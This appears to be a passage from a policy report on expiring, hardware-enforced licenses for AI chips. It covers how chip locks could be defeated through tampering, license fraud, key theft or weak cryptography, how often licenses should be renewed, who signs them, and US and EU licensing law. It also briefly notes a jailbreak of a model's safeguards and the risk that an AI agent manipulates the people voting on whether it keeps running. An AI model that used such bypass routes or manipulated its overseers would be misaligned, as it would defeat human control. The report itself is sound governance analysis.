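### Defeating the lock

The designers list weaknesses including mistakes in the circuits or firmware, physical tampering with the chip, and secret changes during design or manufacture, and they propose a defense against each. Outside experts can review the design, redundant checks can keep one error from disabling the whole lock, and enclosures can detect tampering. To find secret changes, Petrie suggests taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing them with the approved design.

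Some of these defenses may be harder to build than the proposals imply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes Petrie's budget of 40,000 transistors per security block as tight once engineers add the protections that payment cards and terminals need. Blocks with these protections would take more work to design and check. Space is probably not the main obstacle, since even with five times as many transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would take up only about 2.5% of an H100 by Petrie's method of calculation.

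*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) predicts that, without a major effort, controls built into AI chips will "likely have irreparable design flaws" that let people get around them. The same chip has to run AI computations and enforce limits on them, so improving security might mean delaying or redesigning the whole product, which a chipmaker has commercial reasons to avoid. The study suggests putting the checks in separate hardware, so that engineers can design each part for its own purpose.

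O'Gara and colleagues list physical protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among the challenges that still need research. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated tamper-proof chips as moderately feasible and one to five years away.

Confidential computing is the closest technology already on the market, and in 2025 researchers demonstrated physical attacks that defeated it on widely used server processors. Intel and AMD responded that the features were never meant to stop attackers with physical access to the machine. That position is reasonable when a trusted cloud company guards the building, but it is much less reassuring for a developer who wants a model to expire on a customer's premises, where the customer has physical access.

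A manufacturer can fix a firmware flaw, but Petrie warns that the flawed version could remain useful indefinitely to an owner who never installs the fix. Requiring the update before issuing the next license would help, unless the flaw let the owner operate without a license.

### Obtaining or hoarding licenses dishonestly

Even if the lock on a chip worked perfectly, someone could get around it by obtaining a valid license they should not have received. Petrie's firmware proposal points out that smugglers would have to lie to the regulator to keep their chips running. The main defense is random inspection. If inspectors found that chips were missing from a data center, the regulator could stop issuing licenses for them. Attestation could help prevent license hoarding by showing that a chip had used its earlier licenses.

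Attestation can't establish that an applicant's stated purpose is true or that the owner won't change plans next month. Checking for either problem requires investigators, and the proposals don't specify how many a regulator would need for millions of chips. Physical inspections are already feasible, but they take a lot of labor and can't be continuous.

A company that secretly breaks the rules also risks being reported by its own employees. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* predicts that this risk would limit a secret violation to a few trusted people. But it also describes the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped make technical changes that let cars pass tests they should have failed. Whistleblowers may make large deceptions less likely, but a regulator can't count on them to reveal one in time.

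### Stealing the authority's key

Anyone who obtained the authority's private key, or an official who already had access to it, could issue licenses that every chip trusting that key would accept, without tampering with the chips. Petrie would require several signatures on each license, keep the keys in specialized secure hardware, and use different keys for different batches of chips so that one theft would not unlock them all. The manufacturer's key for signing firmware needs similar protection, because someone who had it could make altered firmware look genuine.

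These measures reduce the damage but leave a tradeoff. Petrie wants the authority to keep encrypted backups of its key in several places, since losing every copy would permanently disable the chips, but each backup is another copy to guard. The authority could not replace a stolen key, because the matching public key is a fixed part of each security block. The stolen key would remain a threat for as long as those chips were useful.

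An attacker might not need to steal the key if the mathematics protecting it were weak, a possibility that became much less remote in December 2026. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods intended to resist quantum computers. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

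Petrie's main security block checks signatures with the widely used ECDSA algorithm, which is not one of the post-quantum standards. The companies' statement did not name the affected algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether ECDSA is among them. Either way, the discovery is a warning for chip designers. A software company can replace a vulnerable algorithm within months, but a chip with one fixed signature circuit depends on the same algorithm for its whole working life. Chips also take years to design, so engineers might have to choose an algorithm most of a decade before the last chip that relies on it is retired.

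Petrie's mix of block types, which should include some that resist quantum computers, would give some protection, because an attacker who could forge licenses for one type would still have to defeat the others. But block types that share a secret with the authority must store it on the chip, where an attacker might extract it, whereas the main design stores no secrets there. Petrie also estimates the size of only an ECDSA circuit, not a post-quantum one.

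Firmware licensing is more adaptable because an update can change both the regulator's public key and the method of checking signatures. However, the update needs a signature that the chip will trust. If the manufacturer's signing method were also weak, replacing the license algorithm would not be enough.

### Which attackers could the designs withstand?

How secure a lock needs to be depends on who holds the chip and whether they care about getting caught. CNAS (2024) distinguished between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. A seal that shows signs of damage may be enough to deter an owner who has to hide cheating from inspectors, but it does little against one who has openly broken the rules.

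The *flex HEGs memo* originally required that there be no technically viable bypass, even through sophisticated physical tampering. The 2025 overview by Petrie and colleagues still aims for a design that can resist states, but acknowledges that early versions "may need to compromise on security".

| Who holds the chip | What designers aim for | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A customer who mostly cooperates | Signed firmware and other existing features prevent casual evasion | Whether the firmware contains serious mistakes |
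| A company that cheats in secret | Inspections and tamper evidence make cheating too risky | Whether inspections would be frequent and thorough enough |
| A well-funded secret group | Security blocks stop it from unlocking more than 10,000 chips | Whether the blocks would work as designed |
| A state that cheats in secret | Flexible guarantees leave evidence of tampering | Whether that state could weaken the design or manufacture beforehand |
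| A state that openly breaks the rules | Flexible guarantees keep resisting, which Petrie treats only as an ambition for security blocks | Whether the protection could survive thousands of experts working without needing to hide |

Nobody has independently tested the stronger claims, because no finished licensing system exists for researchers to attack. Petrie's 2025 paper bases its argument on the design and reports no prototype.

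Besides independent audits, Petrie proposed in 2024 paying people to report flaws privately. Chipmakers could pay the rewards, which would give them a financial reason to get the design right. Governments could also relax export controls on the chips if testers found no significant flaws. These plans are sensible, but a prize competition would provide less reassurance against a state that could spend far more on looking for flaws.

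### The case for an imperfect barrier

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that a system is secure enough if getting around it isn't worthwhile for most people in most circumstances. Inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers could help deal with the remaining cases.

The study's chosen precedent, the Biological Weapons Convention, is a poor one. The study credits the treaty with using impromptu inspections to make secret violations harder and riskier. But the convention has no routine inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons program for years after joining it. A determined state may accept great difficulty and risk to break a treaty.

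The argument is stronger where an attacker has to repeat laborious work on every chip. Suppose that unlocking one chip took a skilled engineer a full day. Unlocking 10,000 would take one person about 40 years, or a team of 100 about five months. Such a lock would put a large training run out of reach for many groups. It would also delay a well-funded group long enough for investigators to notice the purchases and recruitment, or for defenders to prepare. Copy protection for games has shown that a delay of a few months can be worth paying for.

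However, a five-month delay helps only if software companies use it to repair the flaws and officials don't assume that the lock has solved the problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that a weak mechanism could create a false sense of security and hold back work on better ones.

Making an attack hard to repeat across many chips does little to protect a model's weights. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that avoiding license limits might require modifying thousands or millions of chips, but extracting sensitive data might require modifying only one.

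## How often should renewal be required, and who should hold the keys?

Even a lock that nobody can break takes effect only when the holder's existing permission runs out. The exposure window, the delay between a decision to refuse renewal and the moment the capability stops, can be as long as

*r* + *s* + *g*

where *r* is the time left on the current license, *s* is the time covered by any licenses the owner has stored, and *g* is any grace period that the designers allow after expiry. In the worst case, the authority decides to refuse just after a renewal, so *r* is the full term.

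Petrie's example license of 10<sup>15</sup> cycles lasts about 6.8 days at 1.7 billion cycles a second. An owner with one more license in reserve could therefore keep the chip running for up to 13.6 days after a refusal, and could spread those days of use over months. A secure clock, which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests as an alternative to counting cycles, would keep running while the chip was idle.

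### Daily or every three months?

If the owner has no reserve, a daily license limits the exposure window to 24 hours and a three-month license to about 90 days. If the decision to refuse renewal is equally likely to come at any point in the term, the average delay before the license expires is 12 hours for the daily license and 45 days for the three-month license.

The length of a license matters a great deal for training. DeepSeek trained V3 in 56 days, so a developer who had just renewed for three months could start and finish a run of that length after the authority had decided to stop it. With a daily license, the developer would have to stop within a day. Misusing a finished model may take much less time than training one, since a day could be enough to search a company's software for flaws. Even daily expiry is far too slow for a deadline like the 90 minutes that officials gave Anthropic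 in June 2026, so an authority would still need a means of emergency shutdown.

Shorter terms also give honest owners less time to deal with a fault, but longer terms give more time to owners whose renewal the authority has refused. Suppose every owner renews a daily license halfway through its term. If the authority's servers then fail, each chip has between 12 and 24 hours left. A 23-hour failure, about as long as the O2 outage of 2018, would stop more than nine in ten chips. If the owners instead renewed weekly licenses halfway through, none of the chips would stop.

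Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, so that operators have time to restore communication some other way, such as by using a satellite link or carrying the files on a storage device. An isolated data center could also receive licenses through a data diode, a connection that lets data in but not out. A diode would suit the firmware design, but Petrie's security blocks have to send out a fresh nonce for each renewal, so they would also need an outgoing channel.

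A single chip could use more than one renewal period. Petrie suggests monthly renewal for the blocks that rely on shared secrets and mentions daily renewal for other types. Since the chip needs both kinds of block, refusing to renew would stop it when the daily licenses ran out. If an attacker learned to forge the daily licenses, the monthly ones could still stop the chip, but it could run for up to a month after a refusal instead of up to a day.

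The authority could also change the term as it gained experience. Under flexible guarantees, the chip's firmware and rules would expire too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests the first versions might last only a month, so that engineers could quickly replace faulty ones. Later versions could last longer, unless AI developed so fast that the rules needed frequent changes.

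A term of about a week, with renewal well before it expires, seems a reasonable compromise for chips in ordinary commercial use. Daily renewal would be easier to justify for a small number of chips in a guarded facility, where staff could respond quickly to a fault.

### Automatic signatures and human reviews

If a million chips each needed one new license a day, the authority would have to produce 365 million signatures a year, or about 12 a second. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Renewing all of them daily would take about 7.4 billion signatures a year, or 234 a second. Computers could easily do this, although Petrie's security blocks would multiply the number of signatures, because each block needs its own license.

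People could not review every renewal, even in the simplest version. At ten minutes each, a million daily renewals would require more than 20,000 reviewers working eight-hour days. Reviewing the chips' owners would make more sense. If 1,000 companies owned the chips and each received a 40-hour review once a year, a little over 20 full-time reviewers could do the job.

Licenses can be renewed frequently without frequent review. The authority's computers could renew an approved owner's licenses every week until an official stopped them. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose automatic approval under normal conditions, with refusal if, for example, a chip has moved to a prohibited country or is linked to a barred organization. Once renewals stopped, the current license would expire within a week, even if the next full review were eleven months away.

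*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a similar separation for governing AI agents. A slow process decides whether an agent may continue and how much computation it may use, and the chip then enforces that limit by itself. Under the proposal, the chip must never have to contact the authority during a task, because a network fault could then interrupt work the authority had already approved.

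### What happens at expiry

The simplest rule is that the chip stops completely. This is the surest way to end a dangerous use, but a mistaken refusal or a long outage would also end every legitimate use of the chip.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that in RAND's version of offline licensing, an unlicensed chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, DeepSeek's 56-day training run would take more than 15 years. RAND compared the idea to Intel On Demand, a commercial scheme that lets customers activate extra features on processors they already have.

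Reduced capacity is less effective against someone who only wants to run an existing model. If each chip ran at a hundredth of its normal speed, an owner of 10,000 would still have the computing power of 100 normal chips. Each answer might take a hundred times as long, which would make a chatbot unusable but might not matter to someone who could leave a harmful task running for weeks. A hospital that needed answers within seconds, however, would be almost as badly affected as if the chips had stopped.

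Petrie and colleagues propose a third possibility, a baseline ruleset that they compare to a bill of rights because no authority could withdraw it. A device could always run any program in a small cluster, provided it could confirm the cluster's size and that its connection to the outside was too slow to join a larger one. The permitted size might roughly match the computing power that criminals could obtain anyway, since denying honest users that much would achieve little.

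The baseline could also include particular programs, such as a weather simulation or an AI model with specific safeguards. An authority would sign the program as safe, and devices could then run it indefinitely without a license. If authorities signed most popular models, companies that only ran those models might never need a license. Others would need one to develop new models or do other general computing.

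Permanent approval is risky because people may discover the danger later. If an authority had permanently approved Fable 5 for use on customers' chips when Anthropic released it on June 9, the approval would have stayed in force even though people found a way around the model's safeguards within days. Governments could also undermine an international agreement by approving their own models, so Petrie and colleagues want anyone designing a scheme to choose carefully who may give such approvals.

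A flaw in the baseline would be equally hard to repair, because a device running under the baseline needs no license and its owner can ignore a correction indefinitely. An attacker who found a way to make a large cluster look small could keep using that method for as long as the chips lasted.

The baseline amount of computation is also hard to choose. According to *Technical Options*, a baseline that is too high would leave the authority with little control, and one that is too low would hardly differ from a complete stop. As training methods improve, a small cluster of the same permitted size could also do more each year. These problems make a baseline unsuitable for the first generation of devices, even though it is one of the better protections against an authority that abuses its power.

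### One signer or several

Petrie proposes that a regulator, not the manufacturer, decide who gets a license. Under the firmware design, however, the manufacturer signs the firmware that contains the regulator's public key, so it could sign a version with a different key or no license check. Dividing the regulator's key among several governments would be of limited use if the manufacturer could replace the check that relied on it. Petrie's later design avoids this by building the key into the chip's circuits.

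A national regulator could investigate owners and inspect data centers, and it would answer to its own country's legislature and courts. Exported chips raise the question of which country's regulator should sign the licenses. Buyers would depend on a foreign government if the exporting country signed, but a regulator in the country where the chip operates might keep renewing licenses for a local company that alarms other countries.

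Several parties could share the power to renew licenses. In a "*k* of *n*" scheme, a license needs valid signatures from any *k* of *n* approved signers. A thief needs *k* keys to forge a license, and *n* − *k* + 1 signers can block renewal by refusing to sign. Suppose there are five signers, and each key independently has a 5% chance of theft and a 5% chance of permanent loss.

| Signatures needed | Refusals or lost keys that stop renewal | Chance that a thief can forge licenses | Chance that lost keys stop renewal |
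|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| Any three of five | 3 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| All five | 1 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Requiring more signatures makes forgery harder, but it also makes accidents and disputes more likely to stop the chips. Requiring three of five protects well against both problems, although real signers might all use the same faulty equipment, which would make the risk of several failures at once higher than the figures given here.

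In *International Security Applications*, a license from any one of several major states could keep a chip running, so stopping it would require all of them to refuse. A new rule, however, would need every major state's signature. Requiring unanimity would prevent one government from imposing a rule that served only its own interests, but would also let the government least worried about a danger block everyone else's response.

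Majority voting would remove that veto. According to the study, major states would probably resist this because the others could vote together against them, for example to approve a rule that slowed down only one country's chips. Smaller states might share a single vote.

### When the signers disagree

A government that had secretly learned to unlock its own chips could refuse to sign new rules until the old ones expired, leaving its rivals without working chips. Letting a majority extend the existing rules would reduce this danger, but with only three signers, any two could still block an extension to pressure the third.

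A signer that could grant extensions alone could also cheat by publicly approving stricter rules and then secretly extending the old ones for some of its own data centers, whose devices would have no way to detect that newer rules existed. The study suggests preventing this by keeping each signer's private key inside a protected processor that numbers everything it signs and will not produce conflicting approvals, though the details need further research.

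Some governments might welcome the veto because they think frontier AI affects everyone and should go ahead only with general consent. In that case, the study suggests applying the veto to chips used for research and development, while chips that run existing models keep working under a baseline. This works only if developers can be prevented from training new models on the chips that run existing ones.

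None of these mechanisms is close to use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates shared cryptographic control of training runs as speculative, with no prototype. Designers have not settled who would choose the signers, what would happen if one failed to respond, or how much delay the extra approvals would cause. Firmware licensing appears in only three of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared.

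Chandra and colleagues would let the people affected by an AI agent decide whether it runs. In each period, verified individuals spend units of a voting currency to support or oppose the agent's operation. The scheme adds the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total, which gives more weight to the number of people than to how much each one spends. If five supporters spend 4 units each, their side scores (5 × 2)<sup>2</sup> = 100. One opponent who spends 36 units scores 36, despite spending more than the supporters' combined 20. Starting the agent can require a wider margin than continuing it, so that small changes in opinion don't keep switching it on and off. A separate safety limit overrides the vote.

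The proposed scheme excludes catastrophic or irreversible harm, so it would not be suitable for the most dangerous capabilities. The paper also notes that the agent might manipulate the people voting on it, and that this problem is unsolved. The vote has no effect unless somebody signs the license accordingly, so the paper argues that the real authority is whoever holds the signing key, whether a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of representatives.

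A similar choice arises over who controls a model's weights. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe "model locking", in which chips encrypt a model's weights during training and an outside body holds the key needed to release them. That body might be a regulator, a treaty organization or a group of safety evaluators. The lock would restrict release of the weights more than use of the model, because the developer could still test the model on its own protected chips and might misuse it there.

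### Stolen and destroyed keys

Short terms don't limit the damage from a stolen key, because the thief can sign a new license whenever the old one runs out. Petrie's proposal to use different keys for different batches of chips would limit it. If the authority divided a million chips into 20 equal batches, one stolen key would unlock 50,000 of them.

If the authority loses its working copy of the key, it has until the current licenses expire to recover a backup. With weekly licenses and no reserves, the first chips would stop almost immediately and the last within seven days.

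Frequent renewal makes it harder to keep the signing key safe, because a key that signs licenses every second cannot stay in offline storage. Certificate authorities keep a root key offline and use it only to approve a second key for daily work. A chip authority could do the same if its chips checked both signatures. Someone who stole the second key could then use it only until its approval expired, provided the chips could check the date reliably.

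### The power to refuse

Whoever can withhold renewals could do so for reasons unrelated to safety. A government could shut down a critic's computers or threaten an ally's data centers during a trade dispute. A manufacturer might delay a competitor's licenses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers this political objection more serious than the technical ones and expects many states to reject any scheme that lets one party disable their chips. China's complaint about Nvidia's H20 reflected that fear, and the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models showed foreign customers how quickly an American order could cut them off.

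Accepting a license from any one of several states is the strongest protection against such pressure. A buyer in Brazil, for example, could keep its chips running with a signature from Brazil, the United States or the European Union, so the United States could not shut them down alone. It also could not do so if it learned that the buyer was using the chips to prepare an attack, because the other signers would have to believe the warning and refuse to sign too.

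Designers could instead limit an authority's ability to single out its targets. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that work only when they can confirm they are near an approved server. If the chips do not identify themselves to the server, its operator can exclude a region but not a particular company. This protection fails if the operator refuses to answer anonymous chips, and it does not help a country whose whole territory the operator has excluded.

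Governments could also restrict their own chips. In what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment, an owner locks its devices into a set of rules for a fixed period and proves to others that it cannot remove the rules early. Here the restriction itself expires, so each side renews its promise some time before the end. If one side fails to renew, the other has some warning before the restriction ends. This approach doesn't depend on a foreign signature, but it works only for governments that choose to take part.

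Another reply is that governments convinced of AI's dangers will impose controls anyway, and that a published system requiring several signatures would be more open than the alternatives. *International Security Applications* also recommends using the technology only on specialized AI chips, never on personal devices, and writing protections against abuse into national laws or constitutions. The comparison with existing controls is only partly reassuring, because renewable licenses would give governments a new power to switch off chips that customers have already bought. An export ban can only stop future shipments.

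An independent record of decisions would make abuse easier to detect. An owner can prove it received a license by showing the signed file, but it is harder for an authority to prove that it did not secretly sign another. *Technical Options* notes that such proof would probably require evidence from every device that holds the signing key.

Owners also need a chance to answer an accusation. Chandra and colleagues want any decision to halt an agent to start with a pause and a review with due process, partly because companies might otherwise reject the scheme. For chips, the authority could grant short extensions while it hears an owner's appeal. That would protect a hospital from a clerical mistake, but each extension would also lengthen the exposure window for a dangerous owner. The authority could reduce that risk by letting the disputed chips run only approved programs until it rules on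 the appeal.

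## Does any law make AI developers renew their permission?

Only law can create a right of appeal or require an authority to explain a refusal. Governments have written such rules for other dangerous activities that they license for a fixed period. The terms below come from the Atomic Energy Act and the rules of the US agencies that issue the permissions.

| Permission | Usual term | What officials re-examine |
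|---|---|---|
| Commercial nuclear reactor license | Up to 40 years, then renewals of up to 20 | How the owner will manage aging parts, and the effects on the environment |
| Registration to hold dangerous pathogens | Up to three years | The laboratory's safety and security plans, and the people with access |
| Export license | Usually four years | The goods, the buyer and the intended use, if the exporter applies again |

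The length of each permission roughly matches how quickly the relevant facts change. A reactor's design changes little in 20 years, while a laboratory's staff and stock of pathogens can change in months. AI changes faster still. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had moved to Fable 5.2 by December, so a three-year permission could outlast several versions of a model.

The review for renewing a reactor license is also narrower than the review for a first license. Inspectors check everyday safety throughout the term, so the renewal review can concentrate on whether old pipes, cables and concrete will last. An AI regulator could keep testing a model between renewals and use the renewal to review what had changed, such as the model's known capabilities, safeguards or owners.

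In early December 2026, no federal statute required AI developers to renew a permission of this kind. The Center for American Progress points out that President Trump's June 2 executive order expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing of new models, and that ten days later the Commerce Department required licenses for two Anthropic models. The administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier models in August but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot tell whether a clearance under it expires.

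### Europe's expiring certificates

The European Union's AI Act contains a renewal rule. Article 44 limits certificates for "high-risk" AI systems to five years for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, and four years for a list of sensitive uses that includes biometric identification. Independent testing organizations issue the certificates, and a provider that wants to extend one has to ask for a reassessment. The testing organization can suspend or withdraw a certificate early if the system no longer meets the requirements, and the provider can appeal.

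The rule does not apply to most of the listed sensitive uses, because providers there assess their own systems and need no certificate. General-purpose models such as Claude and GPT fall under a separate part of the Act, which has no certificates. The European Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, but this power to revoke sets no expiry date.

Article 44 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. Until those dates, the Act does not require providers to meet the standards that the certificates would confirm, so nobody yet knows how strictly the testing organizations will treat renewals.

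### What American lawmakers have proposed

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three bills to regulate frontier AI were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Other proposals deal mainly with emergency shutdown.

| Proposal | Kind | What it would do |
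|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Require approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Approval and shutdown | Put government evaluators inside AI companies, and let the Commerce Secretary block a release or order an emergency halt |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Shutdown, with an annual filing | Let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model temporarily, and make large developers register each year |
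| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown | Let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or stop a model |
| Senate bill 5417 | Shutdown | Address AI kill switches |
| California's executive order of September 18 | Shutdown | Advance the creation of a kill switch and speed up independent oversight |

Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, as a full licensing system that would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. They mention no expiry date for approvals. If approvals did not expire, officials who later discovered a danger would have to revoke them.

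The SAFE AI Act draft would do more after a model's release. Developers would have to keep meeting government safety standards, and the regulator could make them set and stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. But officials would still have to notice a breach and act on it.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill, covers models that cost at least $100 million to train. James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, reported fines of up to $20 million a day and an exemption for incidents during red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Feldgoise and colleagues cite Senate bill 5417 and the California order among recent kill-switch proposals, and note that only some of the proposals would let government officials order a shutdown, so under the others a developer might have to build a switch that only the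 developer could use.

None of these proposals would require developers to periodically seek a new decision on whether their models may continue. Nor would the Chip Security Act, which concerns the location of exported chips.

The bills also face political obstacles. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Of the three main bills, only the SAFE AI Act draft has a Republican backer. Florida has separately sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

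The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September, Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The headline suggests one objection, that a British switch would do nothing about systems built in the United States. The objection is fair for models on American servers. Britain could still block access from its own territory or shut down British data centers, but blocking access would mostly deprive British users.

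### An annual form and a temporary ban

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to requiring periodic renewal. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, and the House sent it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since produced a revised version, which Hashim and colleagues describe as the least prescriptive of the three main bills.

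Under the July version, a large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. It would have to renew the statement every year, or sooner if the model changed owners. A developer would count as large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

The statement contains only the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts. The developer files it and pays a fee, and no official has to approve it or consider whether the model has become dangerous, so the requirement only resembles periodic reauthorization. Operating without filing the statement would cost $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is less than 0.4% of the spending that qualifies a developer as large.

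The bill's serious safety reviews are in a separate provision. The very largest developers would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization, which would report on their safety measures at least every six months. The organization would also have to report within seven days if new information invalidated an earlier favorable finding, and refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

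Congress could turn these two parts into a renewal system with few additions. A developer would attach its latest safety report to its annual statement, and an official would have the power to refuse it.

The bill's emergency orders do expire, but what expires is the ban. The Secretary could suspend all or part of a model's development or use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of incident. The process would run as follows:

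1. The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing.
3. The Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold the hearing and decide.
4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order based on a written finding.
5. The final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding based on the facts at that time.

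If both sides used all the time allowed, the Secretary would have five days after the hearing decision to issue the final order. Keeping a model offline for a year would take a final order and three renewals. An official who did nothing would therefore let the model return, whereas under periodic reauthorization inaction would take it offline.

That choice protects developers from a ban that continues after the reason for it has gone, as could happen with an open-ended export order. It also means that a danger could return because an official missed a deadline. The Secretary could not simply issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

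The bill does address some problems that the June directive exposed. An order could apply to particular users or uses, so the Secretary would not have to choose between a total ban and no restriction. It would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its answers. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them, so a foreign rival that distilled the model on its own could ignore it.

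The bill would also make this process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That probably would not have prevented the June directive, because Lutnick's stated concern was foreign military intelligence. A future official could also avoid the restriction by giving a reason outside the bill's definition.

### Why silence would not end a license

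Expiry is attractive partly because permission lapses even if nobody makes a decision, but American administrative law removes much of that advantage. Section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, applies to licenses for "an activity of a continuing nature". If the holder submits a timely and sufficient renewal application, the old license stays in force until the agency reaches a final decision. Running a model for customers would almost certainly count as a continuing activity.

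A license can stay in force for years past its expiration date while an agency reviews a renewal application. The license for Indian Point 2, a nuclear reactor north of New York City, was due to expire in September 2013. Its owner had applied for renewal in 2007, and the reactor kept running lawfully for five years before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission renewed the license in September 2018. An AI developer with a one-year license could likewise still be operating in month fifteen or month thirty because officials had not finished their review.

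The license would still end if the regulator refused to renew it or the developer failed to apply. But a regulator that suspected a danger without yet having proof could not stop the model just by letting the expiration date pass. A developer might also benefit from a slow review, and could prolong it by answering questions late.

Under section 558(c), an agency normally has to give a license holder written notice and a chance to comply before it starts proceedings to suspend or revoke the license. It can skip both steps if the violation was willful or if public health, interest or safety requires it. An agency may therefore be able to suspend a license within hours in an emergency, but it cannot make the license expire by leaving a renewal application unanswered.

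This conflicts with the design of a chip license. A chip stops when it receives no new file, but its owner would still have legal permission to use it. The regulator would probably have to keep signing files while it considered the owner's application. If it refused to sign, the owner could ask a court to order it to, but the chip would stay off until a new file arrived. The weekly files might themselves count as licenses, because the Administrative Procedure Act's definition of a license covers almost any form of agency permission.

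The act binds federal agencies, so a private developer does not have this problem. An AI company that declined to renew a customer's model key could still breach its contract with that customer.

### What Congress could change

Congress could exempt AI licenses from the rule, but it would have to do so expressly, because the Administrative Procedure Act provides that a later statute does not override it by implication. The Export Control Reform Act contains such an exemption, which covers section 558 as well as the usual requirements for public consultation and court review. That helps explain how the Commerce Department could act so quickly against Anthropic. An AI statute could remove only the automatic extension and leave court review in place.

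A less drastic change would be to cap the extension, for example at 60 days past the license's end date. The regulator would have some time to finish a late review, but a dangerous model could not run indefinitely on an old approval. If the review was still unfinished after the extension, the developer would lose its license, even if the regulator had caused the delay.

Congress or the regulator could also require earlier applications. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long required reactor owners to apply at least five years before expiry if they want the automatic extension. Five years would be far too long for a frontier model, but a developer with a one-year license could apply three or four months ahead. The application would be out of date by the time the new term began, so the developer would need to report any dangerous capability it found in the meantime.

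Early applications help only if the regulator has enough staff to review them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this problem with a proposal for mandatory testing before release. CAISI would do the testing, but developers could release their models if it missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to test their models. If developers had to wait for the tests to finish, an understaffed agency would delay safe models along with dangerous ones.

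If a review runs late, the license could also continue on narrower terms. The developer might be allowed to keep serving existing customers but not to add new ones, release the weights or use the model to train a successor. For large training runs, Congress could avoid the difficulty by licensing each run separately. A run with a defined end is arguably not a continuing activity, although a developer that trained models constantly might persuade a court otherwise.

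### Notice, evidence and appeal

Lawyers as well as the industry have objected to the shutdown proposals. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) warn that it remains unclear who would operate a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. A renewal system raises the same questions, but it leaves more time to answer them because the date of each decision is known in advance.

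Advance notice is easier to give under renewal than in an emergency. A regulator could tell a developer months ahead what evidence it wanted and which faults might lead to refusal. The FRONTIER Act would normally require notice and a chance to fix the problem before even a provisional order, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger was too imminent. This exception is necessary because notice would be of little use during an attack, but it also gives officials a reason to describe dangers as imminent.

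The burden of proof is a harder problem. At a FRONTIER Act hearing, the Secretary would have to show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supported it. Periodic renewal would normally require the developer to show that its model was still safe enough. Supporters can reasonably argue that the developer should bear this burden because it knows the model best and profits from it. But a demanding regulator could refuse every application, because nobody can prove that a model has no undiscovered dangerous capability.

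Both approaches need an agreed way to measure danger. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no trusted, standardized process for evaluating the security risks of frontier models. Without one, each annual renewal decision could repeat the argument that Anthropic and the administration had in June.

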